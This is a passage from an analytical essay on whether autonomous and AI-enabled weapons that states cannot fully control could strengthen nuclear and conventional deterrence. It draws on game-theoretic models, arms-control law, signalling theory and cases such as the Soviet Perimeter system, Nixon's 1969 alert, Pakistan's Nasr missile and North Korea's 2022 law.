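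The model gives little support to the idea that a more dangerous weapon wins disputes. Powell cites the economist Barry Nalebuff's result that if crises become dangerous more quickly, both states drop out sooner and the total risk they run stays the same. A weapon that speeds up the danger for both sides therefore gives its owner no advantage by itself. An owner that could not quit would be in a stronger position, because its rival could not hope to outlast it. But the rival would give way only because doing so ends the contest, as it always does in Powell's model. That assumption fails if the weapons might keep attacking afterwards. In the model, each side can also see the risk growing and drop out in time, which it could not do if the danger jumped suddenly.

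Powell later added military force to the model. In many crises, a state that uses more force is more likely to win the fighting but also more likely to start a nuclear war. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, finds that a sharper trade-off between power and risk makes highly violent conflict less likely and less violent conflict more likely. Uncontrolled weapons would presumably sharpen the trade-off, since each addition to the force would bring more danger. They might then help prevent an invasion while making small clashes more common.

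*Threading the Needle*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, applies the trade-off to states that want to coerce a nuclear-armed rival with conventional forces. It argues that they succeed only if they can defeat the rival's forces while limiting the operation's location, targets, size and duration, and if their nuclear forces are strong enough to make escalation a bad choice for the rival. These limits make accidents less likely and show the rival that the attacker does not mean to overthrow its government. The article predicts that such opportunities will be rare. They would be rarer still for a state whose drones might stray over a border or attack a submarine base that the rival's nuclear deterrent depended on.

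Accident risk can also weaken the state that is trying to deter. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, models a defender that chooses how heavily to arm and a challenger that then decides whether to make a move. If they fight, the conventional war may turn nuclear by accident, and automated launch decisions are among the things that make this more likely. Deterrence has two requirements. The defender must be willing to fight, which it will be only if its chance of winning the conventional war is at least

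1 − αV/(c + nN).

The challenger must also find fighting too costly, which requires the defender's chance of winning to be at least

αV/(c + nN).

In each formula, V is the value the relevant state places on the prize, c is its running cost of fighting, and N is its loss in a nuclear war. n is the rate at which accidents turn the war nuclear, and α reflects how quickly the war would otherwise end. A higher n makes the first requirement harder to meet and the second easier.

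In an invented example, α is 1 and c is 8 for both sides, and accident risk raises nN from 0 to 2. If the prize is worth 5 to the defender and 2 to the challenger, the obstacle is the defender's willingness to fight, and the chance of winning the defender needs rises from 37.5 to 50 per cent. If the prize is worth 8 and 6, the obstacle is the challenger's determination, and the chance the defender needs falls from 75 to 60 per cent. Schram suggests that both sides cared a great deal about West Germany but less about many Cold War crises outside Europe. A state that relied on uncontrolled weapons in a minor dispute might therefore undermine its own willingness to fight and have to arm more heavily to compensate.

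Schram also finds that governments may respond to accident risk with more force rather than restraint, because a short war leaves less time for accidents. The examples are the Soviet suppression of the Hungarian uprising in 1956 and India's actions in Kashmir in 2019. Neither proves the point, since a government can have many reasons to end a conflict quickly. But a rival facing dangerous machines could reasonably decide to destroy them at once, which is the opposite of what their owner wanted.

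### Too much chance, or too much safety

Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, argues that AI adds so much chance to a crisis that the danger rules out any likely bargaining gain. Machines leave less time for decisions, disinformation confuses leaders, and enemies can corrupt a system's data or feed it false signals. Several of these dangers do not depend on the rival's conduct, since false signals of an attack could trigger a weapon however carefully the rival behaved. These dangers raise q as well as p in the calculation above.

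Johnson also thinks leaders are likely to underrate these dangers, since people tend to overestimate their control over events and to see their opponents as more disciplined than they really are. The added risk would then be real without frightening anyone. These problems make it harder for a state to gain in bargaining, but it still could if defying its demands remained much more dangerous than obeying them. Johnson grants that the arguments are mostly deductive, as Schelling's were.

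One of Johnson's points favours the use of machines. If the danger comes from something outside both governments, the crisis is less of a test of wills, and backing down does less harm to a government's reputation. In the earlier example, where the rival would lose 90 by backing down, it took a risk of almost 10 per cent to make it do so. If blaming a machine cut that loss to 45, a risk of about 5.4 per cent would be enough. But the owner could also back down with less harm, which would encourage its rival to wait.

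Supporters of risky weapons can answer that a rival has nothing to fear unless some danger remains. Schelling warned that too much safety may weaken a threat. Kahn insisted on control, but he also wrote that "we cannot afford to make our enemies feel too safe," and that an enemy could never rule out the United States using its weapons accidentally, irresponsibly or in desperation. He thought that a small risk of utter destruction might deter a nation better than the certainty of lesser damage. Some states appear to take this view. *Threading the Needle* describes nuclear postures that raise the risk that any conventional attack will escalate, and forces that mix nuclear and conventional weapons so that an attacker cannot safely strike either.

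But these dangers grow when the rival attacks, so they are reasons to want a high p but not a high q. An autonomous weapon could fit this pattern if its owner controlled when to switch it on and off but not everything it did in between. A state might keep its drones in their hangars while its rival respected a blockade line, then launch them when a ship crossed it, without being sure what they would attack.

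Switching the drones off is harder to arrange. If the owner can recall them at any moment, the rival may stand firm and wait for the owner to lose its nerve, as Schelling noted of any risk that the threatener can call off. If nothing can stop them, the rival gains little by turning its ships around. The roulette box avoided both problems because it stopped only when the Soviets complied. To do the same, an autonomous weapon would have to detect compliance by itself during a crisis, when a ship that changes course may be retreating or only moving to a better position. The part of the system that detects compliance would have to be very dependable, even if the rest was not.

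## The case that states want predictable weapons

A simpler objection to the arguments so far is that hardly any government would choose a weapon it could not fully control. On this view, armed forces reject weapons they cannot direct and leaders refuse to give up the chance to stay out of a war, so the question of whether uncontrolled weapons deter rarely arises.

### What armed forces want from a weapon

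Horowitz argues that many warnings about AI and nuclear war assume that armed forces will act against their own habits. "Militaries want their systems to work," he writes, and a weapon with large safety flaws does not work. Doubts about whether anyone can fully validate AI are a main reason the American military has been slow to adopt it in critical systems. In 2016, while the Air Force was developing its B-21 bomber, the general in charge of its nuclear bombers and missiles said he liked having a man in the loop, especially for nuclear missions.

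In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with Schneider, Horowitz estimates that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. One such weapon is the Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself once an operator switches it on. Some Ukrainian drones now continue to their targets if jamming cuts the link to the pilot in the last kilometre. The pilot can no longer recall the drone, but it is more likely to hit the intended target. So armed forces sometimes give up the ability to recall a weapon to make it more dependable in other ways.

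A state that wants a dependable weapon may not get one. Horowitz describes three stages of trust in a new technology. People first trust it too much, then too little after accidents and disappointments, and finally, with experience, about as much as its performance warrants. He cites experiments in which people who monitored a system with a mostly reliable automated aid did worse than people who had no aid. Those with the aid missed events it failed to flag, and they followed its advice when other instruments showed it was wrong. A military in the first stage might field an erratic weapon believing it was reliable, and a rival that shared this belief would have no reason to fear the weapon's unpredictability.

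Horowitz concedes one large exception to his claim that countries will avoid uncrewed nuclear weapons that weaken their control. In 2018 Vladimir Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle, now called Poseidon, that would carry a nuclear weapon and could in theory wait near an enemy's coast for years. Russian sources have also speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz suggests that Russia relies more on nuclear weapons because it sees its conventional forces as weaker than America's, and that North Korea or even Pakistan might be similarly tempted.

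Poseidon is a better example of a state tolerating lost control than of a state seeking it, because a government that fears a first strike needs the vehicle to obey when the order comes. Dictators who distrust their soldiers similarly want obedient weapons. Horowitz expects these dictators to like robotic forces because a few loyal people could run them from a central post. A dictator who bought robots for that reason would have little use for ones that disobeyed.

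### Leaders who keep their hands free

Political leaders have their own reasons for avoiding such weapons. Reiter (2025), in the *Introduction* to *Untied Hands*, argues that governments rarely tie their hands when they threaten war. They want others to believe their threats, but they are more afraid of being trapped in the wrong war. To show resolve, they prefer to "sink costs" by taking expensive steps before any challenge comes, such as a large military build-up, which impresses a rival without obliging anyone to fight.

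Reiter's evidence comes mainly from the Cold War, for which historians now have many of the American, Soviet and Chinese records. He finds that states never deliberately created a risk of accidental war to win concessions, and that fear of such a war almost never produced any. On his reading, Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not intend the small American garrisons in Europe as tripwires, which contradicts the usual account of the brigade in West Berlin. Mao, Khrushchev and Nixon all tried to seem mad, and none gained by it. He also argues that the Soviet Perimeter system did not let a computer start a nuclear war. Gleditsch, in a short review of the book, agrees that the record contains essentially no case of accidental escalation or of brinkmanship that coerced a rival.

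In a summary of his book *Untied Hands*, Reiter (2025) extends the argument to recent crises. Many commentators feared nuclear war when India and Pakistan clashed in 2025, but the fighting stopped far short of it. Russia's war in Ukraine had not drawn in NATO's forces when he wrote. He concludes that crises stay limited when the governments involved want them to.

This record is weaker evidence about small risks than it seems. If 30 crises each carried a 1 per cent chance of accidental war, the chance that all 30 would pass safely is 0.99^30, or about 74 per cent. A clean record would therefore be likely even if every crisis had been dangerous enough to deter a rival with a great deal to lose. Reiter's archival evidence is stronger because it concerns what leaders intended, which does not depend on luck, but none of those leaders had weapons that learn from data.

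Reiter thinks leaders avoid some methods of tying their hands because those methods would work and leave no way out. He allows that states may tie their hands in narrow circumstances, but expects them to do so no more tightly than they must. A government in that position might choose a weapon with a small chance of attacking over a doomsday machine. Reiter's evidence suggests that such a choice would be rare, but doesn't show what would happen if a desperate government made it.

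### Chinese writing on the control of war

Chinese military writers use the term "war control" for managing when a war starts, how far it spreads and how it ends. Burgess Laird (2017), in *War Control*, found that these writers tend to think commanders can control escalation if they prepare well and seize the initiative early. Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel (2019), in *Dangerous Confidence?*, found that Chinese strategists doubted that anyone could control a nuclear war once it had begun, but were confident that a conventional war with the United States would not become nuclear.

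An armed force that plans to control the course of a war has no obvious use for weapons that might widen it by accident. Sacks noted the Communist Party's attachment to central control, which is another reason to expect China to avoid such weapons. This evidence comes from published doctrine and interviews with experts, but neither shows what Chinese commanders would do if they were losing.

The same confidence could make China harder to deter. If its leaders expected a conventional clash to stay conventional, they might treat a stray American drone in the Taiwan Strait as a minor local incident. The earlier drone example assumed that one attack in twenty would lead to a major war. If the rival thought the figure was one in a hundred, even drones that were certain to attack would create only a 1 per cent risk of major war, which is barely enough to deter. Chinese confidence might also be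 misplaced, because Washington could interpret a rapid strike meant to seize the initiative as the start of a much larger attack.

### Whether wars start by loss of control at all

Schelling's threat depends on the idea that events can carry governments into a war that none of them chose. The standard example is July 1914, when, on a familiar account, the European powers' mobilisation plans overrode diplomacy. The historian Marc Trachtenberg examined this account at the end of the Cold War and found little basis for it. Hymans, Pauly and colleagues (2023) retell his argument in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, a roundtable on Pauly and McDermott's article of the same name. Trachtenberg argued that the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, still had control when, after weeks of strain, he stopped trying to prevent the war and let events take their course. Trachtenberg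 called this an "abdication of control".

More broadly, Trachtenberg objected that strategists had built a general theory of accidental war on this one case. If he is right, a rival has less to fear from a crisis in which drones misbehave, because governments could still decide not to fight over it. Joshua Rovner goes further in the roundtable, suggesting that threats that leave something to chance may neither give leverage nor cause escalation. Pauly and McDermott agree in principle but reply that the net effect is still unclear.

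Other historians and political scientists dispute Trachtenberg's reading of 1914, and his argument does not remove the danger even if it is correct. A chancellor who gives up on peace can start a war as surely as one who loses control of his army. Leaders today might give up responsibility by launching weapons that nobody can recall, making one decision and leaving the rest to the machines. Trachtenberg also warned that talk of impersonal forces comforts politicians who want to escape blame, and an erratic machine would give them an excuse.

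A false theory of how wars start can matter as much for deterrence as a true one. Before the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy had read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, a popular history of how the First World War began, and he told his brother that he did not want anyone to write a similar book about October 1962. A leader who believes that wars start by accident may act cautiously around dangerous machines, whether or not the First World War started that way.

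### The law on weapons that nobody can direct

A government that did want an unpredictable weapon would face legal obstacles. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions bans indiscriminate attacks, including those with weapons that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military target or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the treaty requires. Russia and China have joined the Protocol. The United States has not, but it accepts that the law of war forbids indiscriminate attacks. The Protocol also requires its members to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful, which is hard if nobody can predict how the weapon will behave.

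The ban applies to a weapon's use in its actual surroundings. A drone that cannot tell a tank from a bus would be unlawful in a town but perhaps lawful over a stretch of sea where only warships sail. The law therefore allows some unpredictability. The ICRC (2026) goes further in a position paper, stating that the user of any autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance exactly who or what it will strike, or when and where.

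The Red Cross wants a clearer rule. ICRC (2022) recommends that states expressly rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons because of their indiscriminate effects. The ban would cover any autonomous weapon whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The Red Cross has no power to make this law, and governments could disagree about what "sufficiently" means. But the proposal would ban almost exactly the kind of weapon that Schelling's argument would need.

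China has taken a position that sounds similar. In a 2022 working paper for the talks in Geneva, it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and described the unacceptable ones as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to terminate once started, indiscriminate in their effects, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, which is the natural way to read the paper, a ban would cover very little that any state is likely to build, and would not cover an indiscriminate drone that could be switched off.

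The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Designers must test weapons in realistic conditions and build them to finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else to stop or ask for further orders. The United States went further on nuclear weapons in 2024, when it agreed with China that people should keep control of the decision to use them.

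The directive was still in force in 2026 when Horowitz, who had overseen the office that rewrote it, discussed it in Schneider's interview. He pointed out that it covers how the Pentagon develops and fields autonomous weapons. Separate Pentagon guidance and the law of war govern the decision to use force. Schneider asked what such rules were worth if a defence secretary ignored the law, and Horowitz answered that this would be a problem with the Pentagon rather than with AI. The directive is only a policy, so a later administration can rewrite it, and the deputy defence secretary can already waive its senior review when the military need is urgent.

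Governments have not turned these positions into a treaty. In November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate one. The convention has 128 member states, according to Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. But the conference works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. Over the final night Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" and reportedly objected to "prohibitions and restrictions". Both were gone from the text by about 3:30 on Saturday morning. The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding.

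The conference therefore started work on rules without committing to adopt any. ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate for a binding treaty. Three days later, the ICRC's president told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put fighting "beyond the limits of human control", a phrase from the speech's title (Spoljaric, 2026, in *ICRC president*).

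### Whether a state may pretend

These rules mostly concern what a weapon does. A state that kept perfect control of its drones but wanted a rival to think otherwise would not obviously break any of them, so the next question is how the law treats threats.

In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice reasoned that if a use of force would be unlawful under the UN Charter, a declared readiness to use that force is an unlawful threat. It also reasoned that if a planned use of a weapon would break the law of war, so would a threat to use it that way. The court added that states must never use weapons that cannot distinguish between civilian and military targets. A government that threatened to release drones over a rival's cities, and boasted that nobody could predict what they would hit, would therefore be making an unlawful threat.

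Proving later that the drones were harmless might not help that government. The court's test depends on the use of force that the state threatens, which is the same whether or not the state is bluffing. But the opinion did not deal with bluffs directly, and a lawyer could argue that a state cannot be ready to do something it has no means of doing. Additional Protocol I also bans threats of violence whose main purpose is to spread terror among civilians, which would cover some bluffs once a war had begun.

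Vaguer threats are easier to justify legally. A state may lawfully threaten to defend itself, so it could warn that autonomous vessels will attack warships that enter its waters, without saying how reliable those vessels are. The Protocol permits ruses during a war, such as decoys and false information, and exaggerating how erratic a lawful weapon is might count as one. Schelling's threat is harder to assess because the state creates a danger without announcing an attack. The court considered states that declare themselves ready to use force, and it is unclear whether its reasoning covers a state that merely tolerates a risk.

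The court also did not condemn nuclear deterrence, the most obvious threat of mass destruction. Its judges split evenly on the central question, and the president's casting vote decided it. The court found that using nuclear weapons would generally break the law of war, but it could not say whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The opinion was advisory and not binding, and the nuclear-armed states kept their deterrents. The law on threats would probably not stop a government that believed its survival depended on seeming dangerous, though it would give that government's allies and critics grounds to object.

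### What official positions reveal

Official statements are weak evidence of what governments want. China gives up little by renouncing a weapon it has no wish to build, and a definition that covers almost nothing does not restrict its other programmes. The Pentagon can promise human judgment without saying how much. A state that secretly relied on erratic weapons might make the same promises, if only to avoid blame.

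Resistance to a treaty is just as hard to interpret. A government could block one to keep its options open or because it expects others to cheat, so Russia's conduct in Geneva doesn't necessarily mean that it wants weapons outside human control. *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) offers a more ordinary explanation, that the military value of autonomy is hard to give up when arms control in general is failing. A state can want fast, jam-proof drones, reject any rule that might limit them, and still want each drone to hit the right target.

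A state that relied on uncontrolled weapons to frighten others would have a reason to hint at their faults. Governments normally advertise their weapons as reliable and under control, which suggests that few of them, if any, now use the strategy. Their spending is better evidence of what they want than their declarations, since testing ranges, recall links and weapons that switch themselves off all cost money and may delay deployment. A government that paid for these measures in secret, where they could earn it no praise, would be showing that it wanted control for its own sake.

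## Whether a state can convince a rival that its weapons are out of its hands

To benefit from erratic weapons, a state would have to hint at their faults, and its rival would have to believe the hints. In the game of chicken, a driver can show that he has given up control by throwing the steering wheel out of the window in view of the other driver. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, point out that automation is software, so a state may struggle to demonstrate it before a crisis begins. They compare a state that can't show it has tied its hands with software to a driver who tears out the wheel but can't throw it out of the window, so the other driver doesn't know that the first can no longer steer.

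A state that tolerates risk and faces stronger conventional forces may want to convince a rival that its weapons are out of its hands. It could use automation to make everyone, itself included, less sure what would trigger a nuclear launch. The rival might then limit the size or location of an attack.

### What a rival cannot see

Suppose a government announces that its drone boats will attack any warship that enters a strait, and that nobody can recall them. The rival has to decide whether the boats will act without orders, and whether any order could stop them. The second question is harder to settle, because the government would have to prove that no override exists. An override might be a few lines of code, a password that three officers know, or a radio frequency that the boats check once an hour. Foreign inspectors could take a boat apart and still miss it.

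Schwartz and Horowitz think states would almost never share the source code of an automated launch system, because an enemy might find a weakness in it.

An inspection would also go out of date quickly. The day after it, an update could make a boat ignore recall orders without leaving any outward mark. The same problem arose with nuclear missiles after the Cold War. The United States reportedly set its missiles to peacetime targets in the middle of the ocean, and Russia removed the wartime targets from its own, but neither government could monitor the other's settings. According to Horowitz and colleagues, each side could reportedly retarget its missiles in about ten seconds, and a Russian missile launched without a flight plan would automatically return to its wartime target.

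Proof is even harder when the software learns from data. Nobody can read a trained model as a set of instructions, so a government could hand over everything and still not show how its boats would behave. The rival could learn more by running the model through thousands of simulated encounters, but it would also learn how to fool the boats, and each test would make them more predictable to it.

In *When Speed Kills* (2019), as summarised in Grauer's *Article Review 137* (2020), Michael Horowitz argues that the speed of lethal autonomous weapons could tempt a state to strike first in a crisis, but that it might hold back because it doubted its own weapons or did not know what rules the other side had programmed into theirs. A state need not announce anything to cause this second kind of caution, since outsiders cannot read its programming. But a rival still cannot tell whether the state has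 lost control of its weapons or is keeping their settings secret, and a rival that worries about the programmed rules is still assuming that somebody chose them. If a state hesitates because it doubts its own weapons, those doubts also weaken any threat it makes with them.

A state can show a rival its hardware more easily than its software. It could build a torpedo without a radio receiver and let the rival capture one. Leys describes an American weapon called CAPTOR, which waits under water until it recognises the sound of an enemy ship. Radio signals do not travel far through seawater, so a rival could readily believe that nobody will recall such a weapon in time. But the rival would have no reason to think the weapon erratic, and one captured torpedo is weak evidence about the rest of the stock.

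Even an accident may not prove that a state has lost control of its weapons, because a government that wanted to attack and escape the blame would also claim a malfunction. Leys imagines a Russian air-defence battery near the Syrian border shooting down a Turkish military jet in Turkey's airspace. Russia says it does not know why the system fired and suspects a fault in the targeting software, and nobody outside Russia can check this. Leys thinks the excuse could be useful, because the United States could accept it and avoid a war on Turkey's behalf. In another of his scenarios, an American drone and a Chinese air-defence system destroy each other, along with the records that would have shown why each acted.

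Governments also tend to fix the faults they discover. In 2007, a software error caused eight American F-22 fighters to lose their navigation, fuel systems and some communications when they crossed the International Date Line. A rival that heard about this would expect the Air Force to correct the error. To keep looking dangerous, a state would have to keep having accidents without fixing their causes, which its own sailors and pilots would be unlikely to accept.

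### Why a rival would suspect a bluff

When a state says it will fight, its rival learns little, because a state that intended to back down would say the same. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem, which applies equally to a state's claim that it has lost control of its weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz expect rivals to be sceptical of claims about automated nuclear launch, because a state that bluffs successfully avoids the danger of actually automating it.

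The value of an announcement depends on how many governments would make it falsely. Suppose a rival thinks that one government in ten would really give up control of its weapons in a given situation, and that all of those would announce it. If every other government would make the same announcement, the rival should still put the chance that control has been given up at 10 per cent after hearing it. If half of the others would, the chance rises to about 18 per cent, and if only a tenth would, to about 53 per cent.

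A state willing to lie about its weapons will hold back only if lying would hurt it. A public statement can constrain a leader to some extent. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a leader who declares an automated system active puts his reputation at stake, and that if rivals catch him lying, they will doubt his next claim. A true claim could also make similar claims more believable later.

Sawada and colleagues review the evidence on these reputational costs. Several studies find that the costs exist, but there is less evidence that they are usually large enough to bind a government. If they are too small, weak states bluff, and their rivals test some of them. Sometimes the state they test was telling the truth, so in Sawada and colleagues' model there is more war than if the states had shown their resolve by sinking costs in advance. A rival that doubted the story about the drone boats might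 send a frigate into the strait to find out whether it was true.

Such a test would expose a false claim that attack is certain, because the frigate would come back unharmed, but it would hardly ever expose a false claim of risk. If a government says that its boats have a 2 per cent chance of attacking, a safe passage is almost as likely if the claim is true as if it is a bluff. The frigate would have to make about 34 safe passages to halve the odds that the government was telling the truth, and by then the threat would plainly have failed to deter anyone. A government that threatens only a risk therefore has little reason to fear that lying will damage its reputation, and a rival that understands this has less reason to believe the threat.

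### What could still persuade a rival

Despite these problems, Schwartz and Horowitz think that some states could convincingly claim to have automated nuclear launch. Recent progress in AI has made such automation technically plausible, and a rival may find the claim easier to believe if the government is losing a war or distrusts its own officers. Spies or intercepted messages may also help a rival judge whether the claim is true.

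A state's desperation is ambiguous evidence that it has given up control of its weapons, because a losing government has more reason to take that gamble and also more reason to pretend it has. An autocrat who distrusts his officers would want obedient machines, so his rival might well believe that a computer controls the missiles without believing that the computer is erratic.

Intelligence is more persuasive than a speech because the other side did not choose to reveal it. If a navy overheard a rival's engineers complaining that their boats ignored recall orders, it would probably believe them, unless it suspected that they knew it was listening. But leaders interpret intelligence according to what they already fear. During the Cold War, the KGB developed a computer program called VRYAN to warn Soviet leaders if the United States was close to decisive military superiority. Horowitz and colleagues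 recount that intelligence officers tended to feed it reports that matched their leaders' suspicions, and its results then deepened those suspicions. A leak about uncontrollable drones might frighten only a government that already feared them.

Sawada and colleagues propose a safer use of automation, in which a machine controls how a government signals its resolve while people keep control of the weapons and decide whether to fight. The government commits to a rule that links its resolve to visible and costly actions before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute. An algorithm could then apply the rule by issuing warnings that set off expensive preparations, or even by using up ammunition without hurting anyone.

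Normally a signal has to require enough sacrifice to deter imitators. Under a fixed rule it only has to be recognisable, so the government can use the signal that requires the least sacrifice. If a government is very likely to be resolute, the best rule reverses the signal's meaning. The government then signals only when it is not resolute, so silence indicates resolve.

The proposal still depends on the rival knowing the rule and trusting that nobody has secretly changed it, which is the original difficulty with software. The other method that Sawada and colleagues discuss is a law, which has the advantage that foreigners can read it. They also cite the American system of alert levels. During the Cuban missile crisis, Moscow could see the American alert without reading any code. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, advised against lowering it that day because the Soviets would notice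 at once, although keeping bombers ready was using up large quantities of spare parts.

### How much belief is enough

Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a reasonable suspicion that a state's weapons are out of its hands may be enough to deter a rival. Their argument is much stronger for a machine that is certain to fire than for one that might.

With the stakes used earlier, a gain of 10 and a loss of 1,000, the rival yields once the total risk passes about 1 per cent. The total risk is the chance that the state has really lost control, multiplied by the chance that its weapons would then cause a disaster. The table assumes that the rival faces no other danger and would be safe if it yielded.

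| Chance of disaster if control is gone and the rival defies the threat | How likely the rival must think it that control is gone |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | About 1% |
| 50% | About 2% |
| 10% | About 10% |
| 2% | About 50% |
| 0.5% | Even certainty is not enough |

A machine with a 2 per cent chance of firing seemed a sensible choice for a cautious owner, because the owner would run little risk if it had misjudged its rival. But to be deterred, the rival would have to believe there was about an even chance that the weapon really was out of the owner's control. The owner could deter a less convinced rival only by making the weapon more likely to fire, which would also increase the risk to itself.

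Strong proof that a state cannot control its weapons can also make a war harder to end. In Leys's last scenario, the United States sends a few autonomous submersibles into the South China Sea with orders to sink any Chinese naval ship they meet. The fighting then destroys the satellites that would have carried new orders. Two weeks later the two sides agree to a ceasefire, but a submersible that has not received the news sinks a Chinese cruiser. American officials have to admit that they cannot call off the others. China, now convinced that the weapons are out of American control, puts no trust in American promises and abandons the peace talks.

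### The Soviet system that nobody announced

Accounts of Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, differ over how much of it was automatic. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) draws on interviews with Russians who designed and operated it, and American officials confirmed important details. In a crisis, the general staff would send a radio station part of the codes that normally prevented lower ranks from launching missiles. If the station's instruments then lost contact with the general staff and detected nuclear explosions nearby, the station would produce a launch order. Rockets carrying transmitters would take off by themselves, fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, and send the order to the missiles without help from local crews.

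In Blair's version, a small team at the station carried out mechanical procedures and everything else was automatic. Horowitz and colleagues, who used other interviews with former Soviet officers, give the more common version, in which officers in a bunker would make the final decision. They add that the system would first wait between 15 minutes and an hour in case an order to halt arrived. Some former officials said that the Soviet Union never put a "dead hand" into service, though they may have meant only a fully automatic one. Decades later, with some of the designers willing to talk, researchers still disagree about whether a person would have made the final decision, and an American president in a crisis would have had far less information than they do.

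The Soviet Union did not tell the United States about Perimeter, its system for delegating launch authority. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles that took off 40 minutes apart in what looked like a routine test. Blair explains that it was a rehearsal of Perimeter, in which one missile relayed the launch order to the other. Tracking the missiles did not show the Americans that launch authority had been delegated.

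The secrecy puzzled later commentators, since a doomsday machine cannot deter a rival that does not know about it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) took its title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which makes the same point. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* presents Perimeter as a credible commitment to retaliate, but it could not have been credible to Americans who had never heard of it. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that when the journalist Nicholas Thompson described the system to James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." Blair had described it in the New York Times in 1993, while Woolsey was running the agency. Woolsey may have known more than he admitted, since ABC News also reports that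 senior officials in both countries were still reluctant to discuss the system.

Former Soviet officers explained the silence by saying that Perimeter was meant to influence the Soviet leaders themselves, Horowitz and colleagues report. If the leaders received an unclear warning of an American attack, they could wait, because the system would retaliate even if the warning turned out to be true and they were killed. It is unknown whether Perimeter ever calmed anyone in Moscow, and it cannot have deterred Americans who did not know about it. Khrushchev's successors built the system and kept it secret, but he had announced in 1959 that Soviet rockets would "fly automatically," more than a decade before Soviet engineers devised Perimeter, by Blair's account.

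Perimeter was a case of assured retaliation, meant to work every time once the general staff had switched it on. The United States had a less mechanical equivalent in delegating launch authority to officers. Blair writes that this delegation applied if commanders lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Washington kept the details secret too.

### Nixon's secret alert

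In October 1969, Richard Nixon put American forces around the world on higher alert without telling the public. At the height of the alert, 18 B-52 bombers carrying thermonuclear weapons flew patrols near the Soviet border over three days. Nixon had told his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, that he wanted the North Vietnamese to think he might do anything to end the war. The alert is usually read as an attempt to frighten Moscow into pressing North Vietnam to make peace.

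Nixon pretended to have lost control of himself, but he and his commanders kept control of the bombers. He did not explain the alert to the Soviets, who had to notice the activity and work out its meaning. The political scientist Scott Sagan and the historian Jeremi Suri concluded that the tactic was ineffective and dangerous. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, apparently did not understand what Nixon was trying to tell him, and North Vietnam did not give way. The extra movements of American forces also made an accident more likely.

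Even Nixon's purpose is open to dispute. The State Department's historians note that he may instead have wanted to discourage a Soviet nuclear attack on China, which had fought border clashes with the Soviet Union that year. If historians with access to the American records can read the alert in two ways, Soviet officials could easily have misread it. McNamara's alert in 1962 was easier to interpret because it came with a public demand that the Soviets remove their missiles from Cuba. The flights in 1969 created a small but real danger, but the Soviets could not tell what they had to do to end it.

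### Pakistan's battlefield weapons

In 2011 Pakistan tested the Nasr, a nuclear-capable missile with a range of about 60 kilometres. Pakistan intended it to deter India from sending armoured forces on a quick raid across the border. A missile with such a short range has to be near the fighting, where Indian troops could overrun it or cut it off from headquarters. Analysts have therefore asked whether Pakistan would let officers in the field decide when to fire.

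Pakistani officials say that the National Command Authority, a group of senior political and military leaders, controls every nuclear weapon. But Pakistan has not published a full nuclear doctrine, and outsiders do not know what its officers would do if they lost contact during a battle. Pakistan has good reason to be vague. It wants India to fear the consequences of invading, but it also wants other governments to trust it to keep its weapons safe. Its officials emphasize firm control, but Pakistan also has a nuclear missile with such a short range that India can imagine officers near the front firing it without orders.

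Of the historical cases, Pakistan's is the closest to Schelling's idea, because the danger is that a war might go further than the country's leaders intended. The element of chance would come from a frightened officer rather than a machine, and nobody outside the government can tell whether the leaders would really lose control.

The effect on India is also unclear. India has not mounted a large armoured invasion since the test, but it might not have done so anyway. Its doctrine promises massive retaliation for any nuclear attack on its forces anywhere, including a small one on a tank column. India bombed a target inside Pakistan in 2019 and struck with missiles and drones in 2025. This pattern fits Powell's prediction that a greater danger of escalation makes large wars less likely and small clashes more likely, but other explanations, such as the cost of an invasion, would fit it too.

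### North Korea's automatic strike

North Korea published its threat in September 2022, when its parliament passed a law on nuclear forces that state media reported abroad. Under the law, if an enemy attack endangers the system that commands those forces, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately", according to a plan decided in advance. The law also gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the weapons. It does not specify whether "automatically" refers to a computer or to officers with standing orders.

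Kim gives up very little by threatening assured retaliation, because he still decides whether to strike while he is alive and able to communicate. The automatic strike applies when his control is already in danger, so an enemy has less reason to suspect a hidden override than if he claimed to have surrendered control in an ordinary dispute. The law itself adds only a little credibility, since a dictator can change or ignore his own laws, and its main value is that it makes the threat public.

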